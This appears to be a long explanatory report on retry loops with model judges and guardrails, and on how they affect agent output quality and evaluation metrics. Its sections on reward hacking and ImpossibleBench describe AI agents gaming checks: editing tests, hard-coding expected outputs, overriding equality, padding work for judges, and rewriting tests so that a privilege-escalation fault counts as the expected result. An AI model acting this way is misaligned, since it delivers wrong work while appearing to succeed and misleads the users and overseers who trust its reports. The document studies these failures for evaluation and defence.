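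Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same in nine somewhat older models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. On two other datasets, the best member clearly beat the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer and chose to include items on which they disagreed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that the median of three judges never beat the most accurate one, although that judge had an advantage because it was chosen using the same data.

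A loop could instead require every judge to accept. This suits retrying better than a majority vote does, because it produces fewer false accepts in exchange for more false rejects. But it can't catch mistakes that all the judges miss. When Zhou required Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree, they still accepted 44 percent of the wrong answers, only slightly fewer than Llama accepted alone.

### Revising for the same judge

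The judges described so far assessed outputs from agents that did not see their verdicts or, at most, built on the highest-scoring programs. In a loop with rejection messages, the agent can also adapt to the judge, raising its scores without improving the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied reward hacking using 23 college application essays written by people. One model played both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements, and the author then rewrote the essay. Human annotators with a background in the humanities scored all the versions by the same criteria. Three annotators graded each essay, and none graded more than one version of the same essay.

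With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores, and on the last version the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. The annotators saw no improvement in depth, detail or style after the first revision or two, and sometimes saw a decline.

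Pan and colleagues also had a second copy of the judge grade each version without the conversation that had produced it. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so a general tendency of GPT-3.5 to overrate its own essays doesn't explain the gap. The gap seems to depend on the shared conversation. When author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones, more with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other only one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that, with the same context, the same model is prone to the same shortcuts in both roles.

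Giving each attempt to a judge that hasn't seen the earlier ones is sensible, but the experiment doesn't quite test this. The author never revised in response to the second copy's judgments, and might have found that copy's weaknesses too if it had. A gap that isn't statistically significant may also still be real, since each condition had only 23 essays.

GPT-4 showed a milder version of the effect. Its scores were also too high, but the human scores rose again in the later rounds. Both models are out of date, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with human raters and models from 2025 or 2026. More recent work measures quality with tests or known answers, which leaves out style and depth, where GPT-3.5 did worst.

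The closest recent evidence comes from Zhou, who also tested selection without any feedback. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and the same model judged them. With one program per problem, the judge accepted about 47 percent of the programs, and accuracy was about 27 percent. Choosing the program the judge rated highest out of 16 raised the acceptance rate to about 88 percent but accuracy only to about 29 percent. A blind retry loop with a cap of 16 would do much the same. The model is very small, and its low accuracy as the agent left room for a large gap between acceptance rate and accuracy. With an agent that is right 95 percent of the time, the acceptance rate can't exceed accuracy by more than 5 points.

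### PROCTOR and its judges

PROCTOR, the system in Wahi's field report that puts mechanical checks ahead of a model judge, is meant to improve the prompts of other agents, most of which review contracts. One model, the Critic, examines the cases an agent got wrong. Another, the Optimizer, proposes a small change to the agent's prompt. If the change passes the mechanical checks, a model judge called the Teacher reviews it. An orchestrating agent then applies the change, reruns the agent on its test cases, and restores the old prompt if the results are worse.

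Wahi lists eleven kinds of failure from this work, some of which involved faulty parsing or agents with access to stored answers. Two incidents involved a system that improved itself against a judge.

In the first, a judge compared the agent's explanations of contract faults with those of human reviewers and gave a lot of weight to certain words. The optimizer was not given these words, but it changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the agent's precision in finding faults didn't change.

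The second incident began with a bug in a program that converted human reviews into reference labels. The program marked a contract clause as acceptable whenever a particular piece of text was missing from the record, even if the reviewer had described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law of its jurisdiction required, but it was labeled compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses. The judge, working as intended, followed the label and counted the report as an error. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which made the agent worse.

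PROCTOR changes a shared prompt, whereas an output guardrail loop revises a single answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a theoretical companion paper, points out that a misleading explanation from one refinement loop may affect one answer, while a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect every later answer of that kind. The optimizer can also learn from many verdicts over many rounds. The manager's agent gets at most three rejection messages before its last attempt and normally starts the next task without them, so it has much less chance to discover by trial and error which words make a judge more likely to approve.

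But the agent can learn what to add from a rejection message. If the judge writes that the report "lacks strategic depth", the agent can add a paragraph about strategic depth on its next attempt. The second incident applies more directly because the judge with the outdated price would also lead the manager's agent to remove a correct figure.

PROCTOR also has a retry loop, which is closer to the manager's case. When the Teacher rejects a change, the Optimizer can revise it, with at most three attempts. Wahi's warning that remembered objections can make a loop converge on what the grader accepts refers to these revisions. A change accepted on the third attempt may therefore satisfy the Teacher without being any better. PROCTOR can sometimes detect this because it runs the agent on the test cases afterward. Of the 13 rejections and reversals in its logs, six were for changes that lowered the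 results after the Teacher had approved them, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. A guardrail loop has no such test after acceptance, so the manager would receive the equivalent of those six changes.

The report describes incidents at one organization and has a single author. Most of its ten test sets contain fewer than 20 cases, all the models come from one family, and the results come from single runs. The report is good evidence that these failures happen, but it can't show how often.

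### Making a judge more reliable

Wahi spent six rounds trying to bring a judge's scores for 54 codebases closer to the reference scores. Stricter definitions, rules that capped the score for known faults, and extra verification steps brought no lasting gain. The last change kept the same criteria but had the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after. Exact agreement rose from 42.6 to 51.9 percent, and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points on the five-point scale, probably because a model that gives its score first then writes reasons to fit it.

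The gain is five codebases, or three when compared with the first round, where agreement was 46.3 percent. Experts scored only 15 of the 54 codebases, and a model calibrated on their scores labeled the rest. But the change requires almost no resources, so developers can easily test it on their own judge.

Giving the judge better information has had larger effects. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct outputs a judge accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects. In one test, a judge reached 65 percent with only the output, 85 percent with the relevant background knowledge in the prompt, and 92 percent with a reference answer. A reference is less suitable when many different outputs would be good. On a set of summaries, a reference summary seemed to make the judge flag more correct sentences as errors, although this result depended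 on the scoring method. The manager's judge should therefore get the pages that the report cites rather than a sample report, because a good report might look nothing like the sample.

Another method is to have the judge commit to its own answer before it considers the agent's. Zhou tested this with wrong answers from a model trained to satisfy the judge. The judge accepted 72 percent of them when told to recompute each answer while looking at the agent's version, but only 1 percent when it had to write down its own answer first. Gozel found this method in none of the 24 relevant default configurations of eight widely used evaluation frameworks.

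The method fails if the judge's own answer is wrong. On the number-range task, Opus 4.8 committed to a correct program, and wrong programs no longer got high scores. On a task about reading durations from text, it committed to a faulty program, and the number of wrong programs with high scores rose from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. Having the judge solve each task three times beforehand would have exposed this weakness, at a cost of about 15 pence for all four tasks.

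A judge can't commit to a single answer for a whole research report, but it can for some of the report's facts. It could look up the price of the pilot before reading the report's figure. It would still need a current source, because an outdated one would make it reject the correct price with more confidence than before.

Developers can also test a judge on outputs of known quality. *GPBam* has its judges grade the reference solution to each exam case, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The manager's developer could do the same with a good report, a good report on another subject, and 1,000 words that restate the question. If the judge accepts the restatement, more retries will only give the agent more chances to write something like it.

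## Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent can often satisfy a fixed rule with less work than the task requires. Suppose the manager's agent has submitted 820 words with four approved sources, and the rejection message asks for 180 more words and one more source. The agent could read another paper and write a section about it. The program would also accept the report if the agent repeated the introduction as a conclusion and added a link to a journal's home page. If the program counts links without removing duplicates, a second link to one of the four sources would count as the fifth.

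This example is hypothetical. Rao and colleagues did find dead links, but nothing shows that the agents added them to reach a required number. It's also hard to tell from a padded report whether the agent was exploiting the rule or doing what the message asked. Programming gives clearer evidence because researchers can write tests that a program can pass only by departing from the task.

### Tests that contradict the task

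*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written description. In the one-off version of a task, one test expects a wrong result. For example, the right answer for a function that counts certain integers between 10 and 20 is 2, but the altered test expects 3. In the conflicting version, the original test stays and a second one expects a different result for the same input. The instructions gave the description priority over the tests, so Zhong and colleagues counted every pass as cheating, and the ideal score is zero.

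The tasks came from LiveCodeBench (103 hard problems) and SWE-bench Verified (349 software faults), each in both versions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues discarded any alteration that let the original human repair or the unrepaired code pass. Some defects remained, and *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the alteration had broken the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. The published rates are somewhat uncertain because an agent that repaired such a file could be counted as cheating.

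The eight models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, and Qwen3-Coder. They could read and edit the tests, although the instructions forbade editing. They could submit up to ten times, with feedback on failed tests. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time, Sonnet 3.7 70 percent, Opus 4.1 54 percent, Sonnet 4 48 percent and o3 39 percent. GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and 2.9 percent on the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. More capable models generally cheated more, though the two newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

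Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a test's input and returned the expected answer, changed how values were compared so that unequal ones counted as equal, or counted calls so that it could return different results for the same input. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. The manager's agent can't edit the program that counts its words, so the closest it can come to these methods is to supply exactly what the program checks for.

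### What extra submissions add

Zhong and colleagues also compared a single submission with several submissions and feedback, which is the closest their study comes to isolating the effect of a retry loop. Averaged over all the models, extra submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 percent and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33 to 38 percent.

Most of the cheating therefore happened without any retry. But agents with tools could run the tests themselves before submitting, so a single submission could follow several tries. In one run, o3 wrote a correct program, saw the contradictory test fail, and replaced the program with one that passed before making its only submission. The five-point rise is the effect of extra submissions beyond whatever the agents had already learned from their own test runs.

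In a guardrail loop, the agent often can't run the check itself. If the word and source requirements appear only in the guardrail, as in CrewAI's documentation, the agent has little to exploit until the first rejection message. Retries might then account for a larger share of the exploitation, but the experiment didn't test this case. It also varied the number of submissions and the feedback together, so it can't show the effect of retries without feedback.

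Whether extra submissions are worth allowing depends on how many tasks have contradictory tests. Extra submissions added three passes per 100 ordinary tasks and five cheats per 100 contradictory ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the two effects cancel when 37.5 percent of tasks are contradictory. If it does twice as much harm, they cancel at 23 percent. The true thresholds are probably lower, because some of the ordinary passes were also cheats. Zhong and colleagues read some of the ordinary runs that a model had flagged as suspicious, and most of those they read involved cheating.

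The conference version of *ImpossibleBench* describes a run in which GPT-5 had to add a customizable error code to Django, a framework for building websites, and a test required the code to equal two different words at once. GPT-5 implemented the feature correctly, noticed the contradiction and declined to edit the test. After five failed attempts with the correct solution, it wrapped the error code in an object that counts as equal to any text, and passed. With CrewAI's default of four attempts, the run would have ended when the attempts ran out, which was the right outcome.

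In another run, GPT-4.1 moved toward cheating more gradually. It first submitted a correct repair. In its second submission, it treated the contradictory test as evidence of another bug. The third contained the exact text that the test expected, and the fourth passed with a change that GPT-4.1 called "a bit hacky". The paper presents both runs as examples of cheating, so they can't show at which attempt agents usually begin to exploit a test.

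Letting the agents end a run honestly, by asking for human intervention, made a much larger difference than limiting them to one submission. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. The effect on Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Performance on ordinary tasks fell slightly.

### Instructions, tools and difficulty

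Small changes in the instructions greatly changed how often models cheated on the short problems. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, all of which prohibited editing the tests. Under the loosest, the agent had to write a program that followed the description and passed all the tests. Under the strictest, it had to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the problems with the loosest prompt and 1 percent with the strictest, while o3's rate fell from more than 85 percent to 33 percent. Performance on the original problems did not differ significantly between prompts.

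On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions helped less. Replacing a looser prompt with the strict one lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting version from 66 to 54 percent, and Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 percent. The paper's main results all come from strict prompts, so a developer who writes ordinary instructions should expect higher rates.

Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved ordinary performance and stopped agents from editing them, which helped most with Opus 4.1. It didn't stop programs that recognize a test's input and return the expected answer. Output guardrails normally run outside the agent's reach, so as with read-only tests, the agent can't edit them but can still pass them without doing the task.

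Zhong and colleagues built a simple and a fuller scaffold (the software around a model) for each benchmark. On SWE-bench, the fuller scaffold had tools for running code and editing files, and it increased both ordinary performance and cheating. On LiveCodeBench, most models cheated more with the fuller scaffold even when they solved fewer ordinary problems. Zhong and colleagues suspect that developers train models mostly in settings with tools, which would make cheating more likely in those settings.

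Agents also cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. Cheating in a large codebase still requires some understanding of the code, which may explain the difference. Agents that are able to do the work therefore also exploit tests. On an easy task with a broken check, the agent may finish the real work right away and use its remaining attempts to get past the check.

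### Measurements on newer models

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2026 on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, with the benchmark's prompt against cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cheated in 28 to 30 percent of runs, and Claude Fable 5 in 18 percent. These rates are lower than the 50 percent for Opus 4.1 in the earlier study, partly because they count every run that reached a 300-message limit as honest. Among the runs that finished, Opus 4.7 cheated in 88 percent, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 in 60 percent, Sonnet 5 in 30 percent and Fable 5 in 22 percent. GPT-5.6 declined to finish more than 96 percent of its runs.

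Liang and colleagues report cheating per run rather than per attempt, so their results don't show whether cheating increases with more attempts. The 2025 comparison in *ImpossibleBench* is still the most direct evidence on that question.

Their main experiment shows how exploitation can carry over from one task to the next. The agents first worked through ten sessions in which the correct repair was to update an outdated test, and they kept notes on their work. When these notes were loaded, Opus 4.8's cheating rate on the impossible tasks rose from 29 to 74 percent, while Sonnet 4.6's rose by 4 percentage points and Fable 5's by 1. An attempt cap limits what an agent can learn about a check within one task, but an agent with memory could use that knowledge in its next task. If the manager's agent noted that a longer summary got its last report accepted, it might pad the next one from the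 start.

On other tasks, attempts to exploit the scoring can be much rarer. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, identified attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3 percent, including those that failed or that the agent reversed. The highest rate for any model was 5.3 percent, and seven of that model's eleven attempts were on a single task. However, *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of agent tasks, including mathematical research and office work, concludes that current leading models are still highly prone to cheating.

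Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. *ImpossibleBench* records what agents do when honest work can't succeed, which provides little evidence of how often they cheat when it can. Detection also matters, since unnoticed attempts aren't counted. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models read transcripts of successful cheating, the models recognized 86 to 89 percent of cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which also used LiveCodeBench problems, found a model judge highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating.

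### Impossible and mistaken checks

If a check rejects every correct output, *t* in the earlier formulas is zero, and so is the accuracy ceiling. An agent that works honestly can only use up its attempts, and everything the loop accepts is a false accept. Suppose the agent passes such a check on 10 percent of its attempts. The final acceptance rate is then 10 percent with a cap of one, 34 percent with a cap of four and 65 percent with a cap of ten. Raising the cap makes the loop seem to improve, but it only delivers more wrong outputs.

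Even a sensible check can be impossible to pass honestly, as with the five-source minimum when only three credible sources exist. In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, the agents worked on 50 programs that they couldn't change, each with a faulty safeguard and a correct test that detected the fault. One program gave administrator's rights to users whose role it didn't recognize. The right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. Without notes from earlier sessions, the Claude models stopped the test from detecting the fault in 0 to 12 percent of runs, and GPT-5.6 did so in 36 percent. With notes from the ten legitimate repairs, the rate was 5 percent for Fable 5, between 41 and 82 percent for the other Claude models, and 96 percent for GPT-5.6. In most of the tests they altered, the Claude models made the faulty result the expected one, so the test would fail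 if someone later repaired the program.

Faulty checks are common among tasks that agents keep failing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of the problems (about 82). In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8 percent, they tested functions that the description didn't mention.

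For the audit, OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the results don't show that 59.4 percent of all tests are faulty. The 82 problems are 16 percent of the full benchmark, and the audit didn't examine 362 problems. But a retry loop selects tasks in much the same way. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 equally difficult reports and the guardrail accepts 69 percent of outputs on each attempt, but for 50 of the reports it can't accept any honest output. If the agent never exploits the guardrail, those 50 fail every attempt while the others gradually pass.

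| Stage | Reports with a workable check | Reports with an impossible check | Share with an impossible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Second attempt | 295 | 50 | 15% |
| Third attempt | 91 | 50 | 35% |
| Fourth attempt | 28 | 50 | 64% |
| Exhausted after four attempts | 9 | 50 | 85% |

A report that fails four times is therefore much more likely to have a broken check than one that fails once. But if the agent exploits the checks to pass 20 of the 50 impossible reports, those reports count as successes and don't appear on the list of tasks that ran out of retries, where a developer might have noticed them.

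However, an agent can pass some mistaken checks honestly. In one of OpenAI's examples, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions. A correct solution without that function fails, but an agent that sees the import error can add the function and pass. A rejection message can't make an honest pass possible when the check requires a result that contradicts the task.

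An agent may also have learned a hidden requirement in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an unmentioned parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Such a solution may be perfectly good, but passing the tests depended on information that the problem left out.

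OpenAI at first recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, while others had tests that checked so little that incomplete repairs could pass.

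### Whether the developer is to blame

In some cases, an agent whose output passes has arguably done what the developer asked, and any fault lies in the specification. The loosest prompt in *ImpossibleBench* asked for a program that both matched the description and passed every test, which was impossible. In real projects, a test may also be more up to date than the description. On one task, Opus 4.1 was supposed to stop a program from relying on outdated setting names, but the altered test gave an outdated name precedence. After the test failed, Opus 4.1 reversed its correct change and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse, and a human programmer might have given the same justification.

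The reply is much weaker where the instructions settle the conflict. GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks even under the strict prompts, which included an instruction to stop if a test was flawed. In the o3 run, o3 acknowledged both the contradiction and the instruction to stop in its reasoning, then wrote a program that passed. There is also no sensible reading of the Django task that calls for an error code equal to any text.

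The person who wrote the check may also not be the person who needs the result. The manager asked for a report she could base a decision on, and she may never see the guardrail. If a report with a padded conclusion and an irrelevant fifth source passes, the developer may deserve all the blame, but the manager still has a poor report. The reply is right about where to look for a remedy, since the developer can provide clearer instructions and a way to ask for help. These measures removed most of GPT-5's cheating in the settings where they worked best but had much less effect on Opus 4.1, so a developer has to test them on the model that will run in the loop.

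## What retries do to evaluation metrics

A loop that runs until an output passes will have a high pass rate even if much of the work is poor. A padded report counts as a success, and so does a program written to satisfy a faulty test. A team needs several figures to judge the quality of the delivered work, and only some of them can be obtained from the logs.

| Figure | How to calculate it | What it requires |
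|---|---|---|
| First-attempt acceptance rate | Tasks whose first output passes, divided by all tasks | Logs |
| Final acceptance rate | Tasks in which some attempt passes before the cap, divided by all tasks | Logs |
| Exhaustion rate | Tasks that reach the cap with no accepted output, divided by all tasks | Logs |
| Attempts per task | All attempts, divided by all tasks | Logs |
| Correct-delivery rate | Accepted outputs that meet the intent, divided by all tasks | Logs and independent labels |
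| Wrong-delivery rate | False accepts, divided by all tasks | Logs and independent labels |
| Accuracy by attempt number | Correct outputs accepted on a given attempt, divided by all outputs accepted on that attempt | Logs and independent labels |

An independent label records whether an output meets the user's intent, as judged without relying on the guardrail. An expert could label the manager's report by reading the text and opening the sources, and a fuller set of tests can provide the label for a program. The guardrail's own verdict can't serve as the label, because every delivered output would then count as correct.

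The error rate depends on whether a team divides by all tasks or only by those with an accepted output. Suppose a strict guardrail accepts an output in only 500 of 1,000 tasks, and 100 of those outputs are wrong. The wrong-delivery rate is 10 percent of all tasks, but 20 percent of the outputs that users receive are wrong.

Another easy mistake is to divide accepted outputs by all attempts and call the result first-attempt acceptance. In the earlier case with tasks of mixed difficulty, 69 percent of first attempts pass but only 62 percent of all attempts do, because the hard tasks account for most of the retries. Accuracy falls for the same reason, from 83 percent for outputs accepted on the first attempt to 62 percent on the second, 53 percent on the third and 52 percent on the fourth. The fourth-attempt figure would be based on about 36 outputs per 1,000 tasks, so a small company would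 need months of data to measure it.

### A decline that barely shows

Suppose the company with 1,000 equally difficult reports switches to a cheaper model, and the share of correct outputs falls from 60 to 40 percent. The guardrail still accepts 95 percent of correct reports and 30 percent of wrong ones, and the cap is still four attempts. The formulas for blind retries give these results:

| Figure | Before the switch | After the switch |
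|---|---|---|
| First-attempt acceptance | 69% | 56% |
| Final acceptance | 99% | 96% |
| Exhaustion | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| Attempts per task | 1.44 | 1.72 |
| Correct deliveries | 82% | 65% |
| Wrong deliveries | 17% | 31% |

A team that watches only final acceptance sees a drop of three percentage points. In a week with 100 tasks, about four would run out of attempts instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. But the manager's risk of receiving a wrong report has nearly doubled. The loop retries the additional rejected reports until most pass, and many of the outputs that pass are wrong.

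First-attempt acceptance falls by 13 points and gives a much clearer warning, because it leaves out the retries. How clear the warning is depends on the guardrail. With *p* as the share of correct outputs, and *t* and *f* as the shares of correct and wrong outputs that the guardrail accepts,

```
first-attempt acceptance = f + (t − f) × p
```

If the guardrail accepted 80 percent of wrong reports instead of 30, the same decline would lower first-attempt acceptance only from 89 to 86 percent.

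A decline in quality can also be completely invisible in the logs. When tasks are equally difficult and retries are blind, every figure that comes from logs alone depends only on the chance that the guardrail accepts an output. Suppose the new model's wrong reports are also more plausible, so that the guardrail accepts about 52 percent of them. First-attempt acceptance would stay at 69 percent, and final acceptance and attempts per task wouldn't change either, but wrong deliveries would rise from 17 to 45 percent. A steady acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that quality is steady, particularly after a change of model.

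A low first-attempt acceptance rate doesn't prove that the work is bad. In Amit Verma's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed every first validation because it wrapped its output in code fences, but 48 percent of fenced outputs across the study were valid once the fence was removed. Attempts per task still showed a difference between models that the completion rate did not, because nearly all runs completed. On one set of questions, where each run needed at least three attempts, one per step, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts and Haiku averaged 7.96.

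The cost of a success also depends on what counts as one. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) divide total spending, including failed attempts, recovery and human review, by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $0.54, the price used earlier for generating and judging an output, an accepted report costs $0.78 before the switch and $0.96 after it. A correct report costs $0.95 before and $1.42 after. The company may have chosen the cheaper model to save money, but the price per attempt would have to fall by a third to keep the cost of a correct report at $0.95.

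### One success or success every time

Researchers often run an agent several times on the same task. Two measures with confusingly similar names summarize the results. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, while *pass^k* ("pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced *pass^k* for work such as customer service, where an agent has to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimates are

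```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Suppose the manager's agent writes the quantum computing report ten times and six of the reports are good, a single-run success rate of 60 percent. Of the 210 ways to choose four of the ten reports, only one contains no good reports, so *pass@4*, the chance that at least one of the four is good, is 99.5 percent. Fifteen contain only good reports, so *pass^4*, the chance that all four are good, is 7 percent. Both figures are correct, so the agent can look nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on which one a team reports.

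The gap between *pass@k* and *pass^k* also depends on how much tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent has a 60 percent chance on every task, *pass@4* is 97 percent and *pass^4* is 13 percent. If it has a 95 percent chance on half the tasks and a 25 percent chance on the rest, the average is the same, but *pass@4* is 84 percent and *pass^4* is 41 percent. In τ-bench's simulated shop, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61 percent of single runs, and its *pass^8* was about 25 percent. With an equal chance on every task, *pass^8* would have been only 2 percent, so GPT-4o must have succeeded reliably on some requests and rarely on others.

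The gap still appears in models newer than GPT-4o. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks. In one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash got 26 right at least once in three runs but only 15 right all three times. The gap varied with the model and the kind of task. For GPT-6 Astra, the two measures were equal on another group of tasks, so extra runs would have solved no additional tasks.

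The formulas assume that the order of the runs doesn't matter. Wang and colleagues note that this holds if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. A guardrail loop violates this condition when the agent receives a rejection message or finds its old draft in a folder. The loop also stops at the first accepted output, so the results of further attempts are unknown.

A team can avoid both problems by treating the whole loop as one run and starting each run fresh. In the example, a loop delivers a correct report 82 percent of the time before the switch and 65 percent after it. If the manager needs four correct reports in a row, her chance of getting them falls from 45 percent to 18 percent.

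### An agent scored by its own guardrail

A blind loop capped at four attempts produces an accepted output whenever at least one of four independent outputs would pass. Its final acceptance rate is therefore *pass@4*, with the guardrail's verdict used in place of correctness. When the loop includes rejection messages, the match is only approximate, but a team that reports final acceptance as "accuracy" is still reporting something close to *pass@k*.

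Before the switch to the cheaper model, a team that counts a task as a success whenever the guardrail accepts a report within four tries would measure a 99 percent success rate. A single attempt is correct 60 percent of the time, and at least one of four attempts is correct 97 percent of the time, but the loop delivers a correct report 82 percent of the time. Even an agent that never wrote a correct report would score 76 percent, because the guardrail accepts 30 percent of wrong reports and the agent gets four tries.

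Stroebl and colleagues write that they would not have seen the gaps they found if they had used HumanEval's original tests both to select programs and to score them. They add that using the same tests for both can make scores and comparisons between models misleading.

If the guardrail makes no mistakes, the final acceptance rate accurately measures how often the loop succeeds. It still isn't comparable with the accuracy of an agent that had only one attempt. A fair comparison would allow both agents the same number of attempts with the same guardrail, or allow neither any retries.

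### Resubmission in benchmarks

Some evaluation tools let an agent try again after the benchmark's own scorer rejects its answer. One is Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes an agent that uses tools until it submits an answer, which by default it can do only once. If the evaluator sets `attempts=3`, as in an example with security puzzles, the task's main scorer checks each submission, and the agent can continue working and submit again after a wrong one.

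According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, the evaluator can choose the message that follows a wrong answer or have a function write it from the scores. The evaluator can also change how scores are converted to numbers, where 1.0 means correct. The scorer then acts as a guardrail, and the agent can learn from it. If the results list only the final score, they don't distinguish an answer that was right on the third submission from one that was right on the first.

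Retries matter more when the answer is easy to guess. The puzzles ask for a hidden string of characters, which an agent is very unlikely to guess by chance, so a correct third submission is good evidence that it solved the puzzle. On a multiple-choice question with four options, an agent guessing at random is right 25 percent of the time with one submission and 75 percent with three, as long as it doesn't repeat a rejected answer.

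UK AISI argues that allowing multiple attempts is often a good model of real work, since an engineer may try several repairs and run the tests after each. This argument is reasonable if the agent will have equally good tests when people use it. The manager's agent won't, because there is no scorer to check whether her report is right. A benchmark that allowed resubmission would therefore overstate what the agent can do for her.

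The setting can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, an Inspect version of a hacking skills test, records a correction from May 2026. The code had used each challenge's turn limit as the agent's submission limit, so a challenge meant to allow a certain number of steps allowed that many answers. Extra submissions could have raised the scores, but the changelog doesn't estimate the effect.

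Inspect has a separate option for repeating a request when a content filter blocks the reply. It is off by default in the basic agent and set to three retries in a more elaborate one. The option is useful for measuring whether a model can do a task, but it would distort a study of how often the filter blocks replies, because a reply that gets through on the fourth try would count as an ordinary completion.

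Retries can also make an agent's design look more effective than it is. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues compared three published coding agents with simple baselines on HumanEval's 164 problems in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). One baseline ran the same model up to five times, stopping when its program passed the example tests supplied with the problem. A second did the same but raised the model's randomness slightly each time. A third started with a cheap model and switched to a more expensive one after each failure.

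The second baseline was about as accurate as the best of the published agents. Two of those agents cost over 50 percent more to run, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times more. The papers that introduced them hadn't compared them with these baselines, so nobody could tell whether their planning and reflection had improved accuracy more than extra attempts alone would have. Kapoor and colleagues didn't rule out that such techniques would help on harder tasks.

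The first baseline set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. By Handschuh and colleagues' reasoning, its retries should have been useless. Kapoor and colleagues included it because language models can give different replies to the same input even at temperature zero.

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) concludes that an evaluation must control for cost, because accuracy can rise through "scientifically meaningless methods such as retrying". Retrying is meaningless in the sense that the gain doesn't show that one agent's design is better than another's. It can still be worth paying for, since a manager who gets a correct report doesn't care whether the method was clever. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) has since published cost alongside accuracy for many agents. In one comparison, cost differed ninefold but accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

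### How to score an exploit

An agent's success rate depends on how the evaluator counts tasks the agent passed by exploiting the tests. Suppose an agent honestly solves 60 of 100 tasks, exploits the tests on 20, and fails the other 20. Its success rate is 80 percent if the exploits count as successes, 60 percent if they count as failures, and 75 percent if the evaluator excludes those tasks from the total.

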